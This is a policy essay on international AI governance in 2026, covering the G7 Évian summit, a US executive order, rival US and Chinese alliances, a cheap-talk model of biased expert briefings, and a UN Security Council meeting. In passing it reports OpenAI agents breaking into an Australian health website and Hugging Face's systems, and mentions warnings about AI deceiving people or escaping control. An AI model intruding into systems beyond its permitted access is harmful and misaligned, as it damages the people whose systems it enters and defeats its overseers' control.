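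The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the discussion. Trump brought his secretaries of state, treasury and commerce. He sat between Altman and Hassabis, while Amodei sat across the table next to Macron. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), which drew on accounts from five people who attended, reported that 11 executives took part and that the talks lasted more than two hours.

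Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, said that governments had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten their cyber security, but that democracies could not do this by refusing to cooperate with one another. He announced a "platform" on which several democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finish the plan in September.

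Carney also seems to have wanted Canada to join an American-led AI coalition while limiting the harm if it were later expelled. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an OpenAI official who said that he compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board. The G20's leaders created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their regulators, and Carney chaired it for seven years. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that unnamed sources told CNBC he accepted American leadership of an AI coalition. Earlier that month, his government had announced a plan to help middle powers build an alternative to the big AI companies, which could make expulsion from the coalition less harmful to Canada.

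The participants apparently said little about the Anthropic order. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told Politico that it "wasn't addressed head-on" and that they had discussed interdependent supply chains instead. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had sent the letter, was in the room with Amodei. Trump said afterwards that the administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

The order's influence shows more clearly in what the participants wanted from a deal. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". A week earlier this would have been an odd offer because the allies already had access, but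 after 12 June Washington and the American companies could use access to bargain.

The allies also kept working with the United States. On 25 and 26 June, while the models were still unavailable to ordinary users, the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, its alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Ten new partners joined as a result, including the EU and Germany.

### What Altman, Hassabis and Amodei proposed

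The lunch was closed to the press. Axios' *New global order* (2026) gives the fullest account of the executives' remarks, and its reporter confirmed key passages afterwards. It is the source for the quotations from Hassabis and Amodei below and for Altman's remarks about the role of AI laboratories. OpenAI itself briefed reporters on Altman's main proposal.

Altman asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial expert analysis of what AI can do and how it might go wrong, and give governments a place to cooperate. He told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", and said that no single laboratory should make the decisions. He did not suggest in any of his reported remarks that the forum should be able to stop the release of a model that failed.

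Altman's phrase "globally accepted" also does not specify who would belong. Lehane, explaining the idea afterwards, spoke of democratic countries led by the United States. That group is much narrower, and its standard would still need China's agreement to count as global.

Hassabis wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. Washington is best able to make the companies comply because most of them are under American jurisdiction. But it had just cut off its allies without giving Anthropic specific reasons. Mensch, who competes with the American laboratories, warned that owning and enforcing the standards was the surest way to become "unassailable" in foreign markets. He clearly has a commercial interest in the matter, as do the American executives who want the United States to write the rules.

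**Amodei's appeal for unity.** Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over the rollout of advanced AI. Axios took him to mean that democracies should stand together against authoritarian governments. Others have read the remark as a plea for consistent rules across countries, which would suit any company that sells worldwide. CNBC's sources support the first reading. They said Amodei wanted cooperation on access to frontier models, on trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and on the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. These goals fit an alliance better than a plan for testing. He and Hassabis both wanted the United States to lead, the sources said, although the American government had just forced Amodei's best products off the market.

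It is unclear how warmly the leaders received any of this. Lehane saw "a coalescing" of countries and companies around a standards forum, but he was describing his own company's proposal. The other companies Axios asked about the discussion did not immediately reply (*Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). But Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia told Politico that standards were the most realistic thing to agree on, and Macron's platform resembles what Altman had asked for.

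### What the leaders adopted

The G7 leaders unanimously adopted nine declarations at Évian. Macron listed their subjects as geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online. None was about frontier AI or created the forum, standards body or alliance that the executives had described.

Child safety was the main AI commitment. In the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), the leaders called on companies to build protective default settings into chatbots, including parental controls and ways to establish a user's age. They wrote that online services "must implement" effective measures to find and remove sexual abuse material. Their ministers are to assess progress by the end of 2026. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also supported the text. It is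 only a declaration, but it at least assigns responsibilities and sets a deadline for reviewing progress.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate". The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own framework for reporting by AI developers, which their digital ministers had commended in May.

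Bitter reads more into the texts than they contain when he writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to common standards for assessing AI models. The words come from the call on minors, where the assessments are meant to measure AI's effect on children's safety. A test of whether a chatbot is suitable for a 12-year-old would not show whether the model can hack into a power station.

The results count against the claim that few parties agree faster than many. The seven governments agreed on nine texts, but on frontier AI they agreed mostly to keep talking. Because the G7 works by consensus, one reluctant member can hold up a text as easily as in a much larger body. In May, American reservations had already weakened the digital ministers' statement on the sustainability of data centres, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit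 shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) reports that France even moved the summit to avoid a clash with Trump's birthday, so that he would attend.

Officials had worked on the declarations for months, and the executives spoke only on the last day, so there was no time to add their proposals to the texts. The platform that Macron announced is a better measure of what the lunch achieved, but in June it was a plan for another meeting.

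### Standards that someone enforces

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks governments should accept the companies' offer and then change it. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argues that the executives mainly wanted to avoid conflicting national rules, which he considers a legitimate business concern. He fears that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be doing something. He therefore wants governments and civil society to help write the standards, and he wants compliance to be compulsory.

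Wheeler's precedents come from finance. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which writes standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Central bank governors founded the committee in 1974, so Wheeler is wrong that the G7 created it after the 2008 crisis. The crisis led to the committee's third set of rules, Basel III. The mistake doesn't undermine his point that a small, informal group can write a non-binding standard, which governments can then enforce through their own laws and markets.

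For AI, this would mean a forum writing the tests and each member barring models that fail them from its market. The EU is the closest to being able to bar such models, because its AI law already requires companies to test their models and inform regulators. The United States is further away, because its scheme for seeing models before release is voluntary.

However, Washington has the power to enforce standards. It took two frontier models off the market with a single letter, but it had no published standard from which Anthropic or the allies could learn what would trigger such a letter. If the government tied that power to agreed tests, it would meet Wheeler's main demand and address much of Anthropic's complaint. Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board is less useful here, because the board cannot compel its members to do anything.

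Wheeler is probably too dismissive of voluntary standards, which he calls mere suggestions. A common test gives customers and legislators something to cite, even if no law requires it. He also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, for example by requiring them to let other firms' applications connect to their models and to give outsiders access to computing power. Those are reasonable aims for competition policy, but they have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Including civil society as well would make the negotiations more like those in Geneva, and the small group would lose some of the speed that was its main attraction. Of his two changes, the proposals most need enforcement.

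Neither change deals with China, which, as Bitter notes, the G7 framework excludes. Compulsory tests would still apply to Chinese companies that wanted to sell their models in G7 countries, much as money-laundering rules apply to banks elsewhere. But they would do little about Chinese open-weight models or systems that China uses at home. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, thought the Évian format raised serious questions about legitimacy and representation, though it accepted that a more flexible G7 may respond faster.

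### Executives and presidents as fellow members

The executives joined the G7 for one lunch. The AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva three weeks later, on 8 July 2026, gives company leaders a more lasting place because they are members alongside heads of state.

The commission's members include leaders from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. None of these countries is in the G7, and most are far from having a frontier AI company. The commission also includes senior people from companies such as Microsoft, Google, Qualcomm and Cohere. Benioff, who helped launch it, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere had both attended the lunch in Évian.

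The UN's telecommunications agency based the commission on the older Broadband Commission, which it runs with UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The Broadband Commission publishes reports and promotes targets for spreading internet access but does not regulate anyone. The new commission also puts internet access first.

This makes it a poor test of whether companies and governments could set safety standards together. A president who wants more citizens online and a company that wants more customers have compatible goals, but in a standards body the same company might have to help write a test that its next model would fail. The commission's members have not taken on the job of deciding which models are safe to release. The commission could still be useful to governments that rarely meet the people who run these companies. Togo, for example, had no seat at Évian.

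## What the United States and China want from international forums

The UN's forum and the G7's proposed standards both depend on what the United States will accept, and neither would restrain Chinese developers unless the Chinese government agreed. President Trump rejects international control of AI outright. President Xi wants a global framework based on broad consensus, and in July 2026 his government founded an international organisation in Shanghai to promote it. Both presidents want AI development in their own countries to continue at a fast pace.

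### The American case against global control

*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also announced that American government documents would use the term "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The leaders who spoke after him continued to call it "artificial intelligence".

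Trump's argument is partly about sovereignty. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that in the same speech he rejected global taxes and global government and argued that nations have a right to remain sovereign. Applied to AI, this is mostly a claim about accountability, since Americans who dislike a global AI rule cannot vote out the UN officials or foreign governments that helped write it, as they could a president.

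Trump also cites the race with China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on social media the day before the speech, and he told the Assembly that his government would encourage the technology and "not rein it in", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. A treaty that limited computing power would restrict the United States the most, because it has the most computing power. A rival that signed and then cheated could catch up while American companies kept to the limits.

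This argument holds against a limit that China could evade. If both countries obeyed the same limit, the United States could keep its lead, but each would have to inspect the other's data centres.

Trump also doubts that there is much to control. He told the Assembly that the people who had predicted disaster from global warming were now predicting that AI would kill everyone. Eight days earlier, in a call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Guterres, who addressed the Assembly less than an hour before Trump, had a new brief from the UN's Scientific Panel warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump's government was more cautious in June, when he signed an order that treats advanced AI as a source of new national security problems.

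### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off a signing in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the final version was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out how the government hopes to handle dangerous models without regulating their developers:

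1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
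4. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, partly in order to protect critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order gives them no new duties. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The test covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. Other governments have no role in designing the test and do not see the results. An ally that wanted to know whether a new model could attack its power grid would have to ask Washington or the company.

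The government itself relied on voluntary cooperation for only ten days before it barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. The ban was consistent with the executive order, which leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. But officials evidently thought they had to be able to compel a developer in a serious case.

The best objection to Trump's position is that a government that answers only to American voters has little reason to consider the foreigners its decisions affect, such as those who lost access under the ban.

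An American official could reply that a UN body would be no more accountable to those users, since many of its members do not hold free elections. Each country can also regulate the AI sold in its own market, as the EU does. Such regulation is a reasonable way to protect consumers, but it is much less help against cyberattacks launched from abroad or to a country that depends on American models.

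### Why Washington signed in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government nevertheless joined 91 countries and international organisations in endorsing the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. A government that endorses such a text gives no one power over itself and breaks no law if it later acts differently. Brookings infers that Washington may be open to cooperation on these terms while still opposing binding rules and new governing bodies.

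That cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States had refused to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, which was also only a declaration. The New Delhi declaration suited Washington better because it was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and Kratsios had American products to promote. Under the American AI Exports Program, other countries can build their own systems on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home. A new US Tech Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would help them do it.

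Kratsios presented all this as a way for countries to gain "strategic autonomy". The June ban made that claim harder to believe.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain alliance, in December 2025. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined around the second summit, in June 2026: the EU, Germany, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. They brought the total to 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than 12 other countries took part as affiliates.

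At that summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement has more signatories than Pax Silica has members, so some governments must have supported the American approach without joining the group.

In July the State Department offered to fund a first project through three agreements of $1 million to $50 million each. The project is a digital platform that would certify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so they clear customs faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities would test it first, and other members could join later if it worked.

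In the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it has no public framework or roadmap. They also thought its funding was small for its ambitions. These complaints are reasonable, but a platform that speeds up shipments would at least give members something they could use, which few AI declarations have done.

The bigger problem is that a customs platform does nothing about what many members want. According to the same participants, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after the Fable 5 suspension. Pax Silica is also not meant to deal with dangerous models. If two members disagreed about whether a model was safe to release, they would have to settle it elsewhere.

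### The Chinese case for a global framework

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

Xi returned to these themes at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in a speech that the state news agency Xinhua published in English as *Full text* (2026). He called AI a product of humanity's collective wisdom and said it should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He argued that poorer countries needed help to build their own capacity, or AI would create a "new historical injustice".

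Xi also objected to governments stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting their own security above other countries'. He did not name the United States, but Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) notes that Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. So the claim that AI should be open to all is also an argument for lifting restrictions on China.

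He promised that over five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, build cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The training comes to only about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. Some participants in the July discussion thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open-source models than through its diplomatic promises.

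Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that China supports the UN as the "main channel" for global AI governance, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He and Xi both want a framework based on broad consensus. Such a framework would be hard to turn against China, so it is fairly safe for Beijing to support.

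The United States can also veto any Security Council resolution, and no treaty would bind it unless it joined. Trump therefore exaggerates the UN's power over the United States when he talks of a scheme to control AI. But his government has some reason to be wary of non-binding texts, because other countries could cite them when they regulate American products.

The most serious objection to China's position is that China asks for global governance without offering to limit its own developers. Just before the General Assembly's meetings in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither China nor the United States signed the call, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

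Chinese officials can reply that they regulate AI at home. On 14 September, they published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommendations for dealing with them. They can also argue that limits agreed now would lock in the gap between rich and poor countries. But a limit on only the most powerful models would not stop anyone from using AI in a clinic or a school. Most developing countries are far from building a frontier model, so the limit would mainly slow down the United States and China.

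### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at its 2025 conference, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

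Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. No G7 or EU country signed. By Reuters' count, African countries made up about a third of the signatories, although participants in the July discussion said that few had joined.

Membership had grown to 38 founding members by November, when China became the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

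Anna Sytnik gives the most detailed account of WAICO's rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. She sits on an expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China. Each member of WAICO has one vote in its council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. A secretariat does the daily work, and arbitration of disputes between members is not compulsory.

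The members are formally equal, but in practice China has some advantages as the founder, since the headquarters is in Shanghai and the Chinese government is the official keeper of the agreement. Sytnik found no rule requiring the chair to rotate between regions and no permanent body of independent scientists. States, companies and private individuals may give money if the council approves. The agreement does not cap any one donor's share or require a public register of gifts, so a wealthy government or company could pay for a large part of the work without outsiders finding out.

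Participants in the July discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Sytnik argues that China needs a new organisation even if the UN is the main channel, because the UN can bring 193 countries together to agree on principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. WAICO is supposed to train specialists, set up joint projects and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it.

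This is a good reason to have a development agency, but a weaker one for letting the same agency set standards, because the country most able to supply the technology would also help set the rules for it. There is little to judge WAICO by so far. At its first meeting, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian diplomat at the meeting also condemned technology sanctions and the military use of AI, although the agreement excludes military AI.

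### Countries that want both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. The WAICO agreement allows this, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that members of Pax Silica could be expelled if they also join the Chinese organisation. The warning was still a draft when she wrote, and hers is the only account of it. Singapore, another Pax Silica member, was still considering an invitation to WAICO.

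A country in Kazakhstan's position has good reasons to join both. It can seek American chips and Chinese training, and if one supplier cuts it off, it can turn to the other. If Washington enforced the warning, smaller countries would have to choose a side, a division that several participants in the July discussion feared.

China's official position is that countries do not have to choose sides. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, its ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China risked nothing with the invitation, since Trump was very unlikely to accept, and it made China look more open than the United States.

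### What the two governments agree on

The two governments are closest on the pace of AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September, Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Neither government has offered to accept a treaty that would slow its own developers.

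Each side suspects that a slowdown would help the other. Trump told Huang that critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, wrote that Amodei's real aim was to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Both suspicions have some basis, because who benefits from a slowdown depends on its terms. A pause by American companies alone would let Chinese ones catch up. Along with their appeals, the American executives also called for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, which would have helped the United States stay ahead.

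Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and both prefer to put any binding rules in their own national law. They also worry about some of the same dangers. Chinese regulators warn in their new safety framework that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to scale up, and American officials are supposed to test for cyber ability under Executive Order 14409. The Chinese regulators also stress the need to watch for AI progress that outruns people's ability to control it. Participants in the July discussion disagreed about how seriously to take such statements. Some thought Chinese policymakers would act on catastrophic risk only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Others thought recent American models had already begun to change those policymakers' minds.

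Cyberattacks are therefore a more promising subject than the speed of AI development for the Super Intelligence Dialogue, the US–China talks announced in September. Either government could warn the other about an attack without slowing its own companies.

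## Whether executives who brief governments inform them or steer them

A government that wants to act on frontier AI, alone or in any of these forums, first has to learn what the newest systems can do. Much of what it hears comes from the people who sell them. Even without lying, executives who profit from the technology can steer a government by choosing which dangers to describe and which remedies to propose, and officials may never notice what was left out.

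Suppose a chief executive warns ministers about biological weapons and AI escaping human control, and recommends common standards for testing. Even if all of this is true, ministers who spend the afternoon on those dangers are not asking about copyright, lost jobs or who should pay when an AI system does damage. Testing standards also favour large companies over small ones, because large companies can afford the tests and will probably help write the standards. The warning itself can attract investors, because a product that might endanger humanity sounds powerful. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Yoshua Bengio briefed the Security Council in September 2026, he acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt.

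### What outsiders cannot find out for themselves

The usual reply is that nobody else has the information. Amodei told the Council at the same meeting that AI could barely write a line of code four years earlier and now writes most of the code at Anthropic, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. He expected something like a "country of geniuses" in data centres within a year or two, perhaps sooner. Only Anthropic can measure how much of its code AI writes, and nobody can check the prediction yet, so the ambassadors could not verify either claim, but they also had no better source.

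An incident in Australia had just shown how much a government can depend on a company for information. On 18 July, an OpenAI agent got into a health department website that holds statistics on medical spending. OpenAI told the Australian government 54 days later, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on the day the Council met, and criticised the company for the delay.

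Outsiders do find some things out. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions they had taken over five days. The UN's Scientific Panel described the same attack in a brief published as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But both accounts came after the damage. A government that wants to know about a dangerous ability before someone uses it will often have to ask the developer and decide how much of the answer to believe.

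### How much an interested expert can credibly say

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave economists' standard analysis of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). To apply their model to AI, suppose a minister, advised by an expert, must decide how strictly to regulate a new system, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 1 (a complete ban). The right answer is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and only the expert knows it.

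The minister's loss is the square of the distance between her decision and the right answer, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad. The expert's loss has the same form, but he wants her to choose a number higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b. She knows the size of this bias. He can say anything without penalty, and she cannot check it.

If b = 0.1 and the minister believed exact numbers, an expert who knew that the answer was 0.4 would say 0.5. The minister would learn to subtract 0.1, so the expert would say 0.6, and so on. The minister therefore cannot rely on any exact number the expert reports.

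A vaguer message can. Suppose the expert says only whether the answer is below or above some boundary, x. If he says "low", the minister does best to choose the middle of the lower range, x/2. If he says "high", she chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. He will be honest on both sides of the boundary only if, when the truth is exactly x, he likes the two decisions equally. His favourite decision at that point, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

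x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

When the expert's bias b is 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.3, and the minister chooses 0.15 if he says "low" and 0.65 if he says "high". An expert who knows that the answer is 0.2 would like her to choose 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he has no reason to lie. A message with three grades would work only if his bias were below about 0.083, so at 0.1 the minister can learn only whether the answer is "low" or "high". The boundary falls to zero at b = 0.25. At that bias or above, the expert would say "high" whatever the truth was, so the minister would learn nothing from his advice.

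Even the crude message cuts the minister's average loss by 63 per cent compared with guessing, which is a good argument for hearing biased experts when no others are available.

The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. An executive who wants looser rules than he should has a bias of −0.1, which moves the boundary to 0.7. When he says "high", the minister knows the answer lies between 0.7 and 1. When an executive who profits from alarm says "high", she learns only that it lies above 0.3. People who call the companies' warnings a marketing stunt are in effect claiming that the bias runs towards alarm.

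Executives who brief governments probably have commercial reasons both to emphasise and to play down how powerful AI is. Talk of enormous power may attract investors, but it may also lead to strict rules, which would delay products and cost money. A minister can therefore learn more from a specific request than from a general warning, because she can ask what the executive would lose if the request were granted.

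### Why it helps to hear people who disagree

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second expert in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). In their model, if both experts are biased in the same direction, the minister gains nothing by consulting both instead of only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because each has a reason to correct exaggerations that suit the other. One round of statements still does not reveal the whole truth, but it can emerge if the experts can rebut each other.

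By this standard, hearing from two heads of American companies that sell access to their own models is not much better than hearing from one. The Security Council's format is also poor, because briefers usually each read a prepared speech and members then read theirs. The Council would probably learn more if the briefers questioned one another.

Both models are far simpler than a real briefing. Their experts know the truth exactly, whereas developers are often unsure what their next system will do. Lying carries no penalty in the models, but employees, rivals or regulators may expose an executive who misleads the Council. The minister can also act on what she hears, but the Council's fifteen members want different things and may be unable to act together.

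The limitation that matters most to the critics is that the question is fixed in the models, whereas a real briefer chooses the subject. A minister who knows an executive's bias can discount his answer about biological weapons, but she needs to hear from speakers with other concerns to learn that she should have asked about something else.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The meeting was planned, although *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) describes it as an emergency session. The Council's published schedule listed it as its 10,228th meeting, under the ordinary agenda item on maintaining international peace and security, according to 红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026). Altman's participation had been public since the previous week.

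It was, however, the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. Amodei similarly told members that these questions were too serious to leave to economy or telecommunications ministries.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the four briefers said. The table adds what each briefer or their organisation could gain.

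| Briefer | Warned of | Asked for | Stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power, loss of control | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | More weight for the Panel, and support for the kind of research he leads |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Loss of control, concentrated power | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats | One set of tests instead of many, and a better reputation after the July attack |
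| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Biological weapons and other misuse, loss of control | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; verification; common tests; incident notification | Rules that also bind rivals, and credit for a company that sells itself on safety |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Powerful AI in too few hands; fear-based stories about AI | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did; disclosure standards; more open-source AI | More business for a platform on which people share open models |

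Bengio has no frontier model to sell, but he has interests too. He is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designed to be safe. An agreement to promote such work could help LawZero, much as open-source policies would help Hugging Face.

All four wanted some system for reporting incidents. Their agreement carries more weight than any single warning because their interests differ so much. Altman's support also strengthens the case for the proposal, since his company's agents had carried out the summer's best-known attack. How much of a burden reporting would be for OpenAI depends on details he did not settle, such as the deadline and who would see the reports.

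Only Bengio asked for licences, which would constrain the companies most because a regulator could refuse to grant one. Altman came close when he said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. But in his reported remarks, as at Évian, he did not ask for anyone outside the company to have the power to refuse permission.

Delangue's speech best shows how a rival interest can bring out facts. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he told the Council his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because the model was less restricted than comparable American tools. Delangue had a strong reason to tell this story, since it makes open models look useful. It also showed that safeguards of the kind Altman's and Amodei's companies use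 can hinder defenders, which those two executives had no reason to mention.

Amodei also promoted his own company's work, citing a molecular machine whose discovery Anthropic had just announced as an example of AI's benefits. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a New York Times article from the same month, reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Council had nobody present to raise the Copenhagen group's role.

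### The Chinese companies that did not brief

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, could have spoken from a different position. Both were invited to make statements, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*, although a source said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, still expected representatives of both companies to attend on the day.

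They almost certainly did not speak. A French official's list of briefers from the day before did not include them. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, named only the four in the table, and it is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that addressed the Security Council.

This was a loss for the Council, because the heads of China's leading developers have rarely said in public whether their systems might deceive people or escape control. If DeepSeek had reported the same behaviour as OpenAI and Anthropic did, Chinese state media would have found it harder to dismiss the American warnings as a "Cold War playbook". A denial would also have been useful, because the other briefers could have asked what tests supported it.

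### How governments answered

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he added, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He told members that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, and he wanted the UN to focus on sharing good practice so that each country could build its own expertise.

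That last point is a good argument for better information, including the common tests that Altman and Amodei had just requested. Governments could share test results without creating a regulator, so Kratsios might have accepted part of their request, but he did not take it up.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of governance based on consensus "as soon as possible", with technical standards and emergency measures, according to the Russian technology site CNews. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that technology giants should submit to the law and to public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Most of these companies are American. The executives and the ambassador were asking for somewhat similar things, which probably made the executives' case harder to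 make in Washington.

European governments were the most receptive. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said technology leaders were right to tell governments plainly not to rely on them alone to prevent disasters. He added that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Just after Delangue had asked people to stop using science-fiction imagery, Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, and AI to the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

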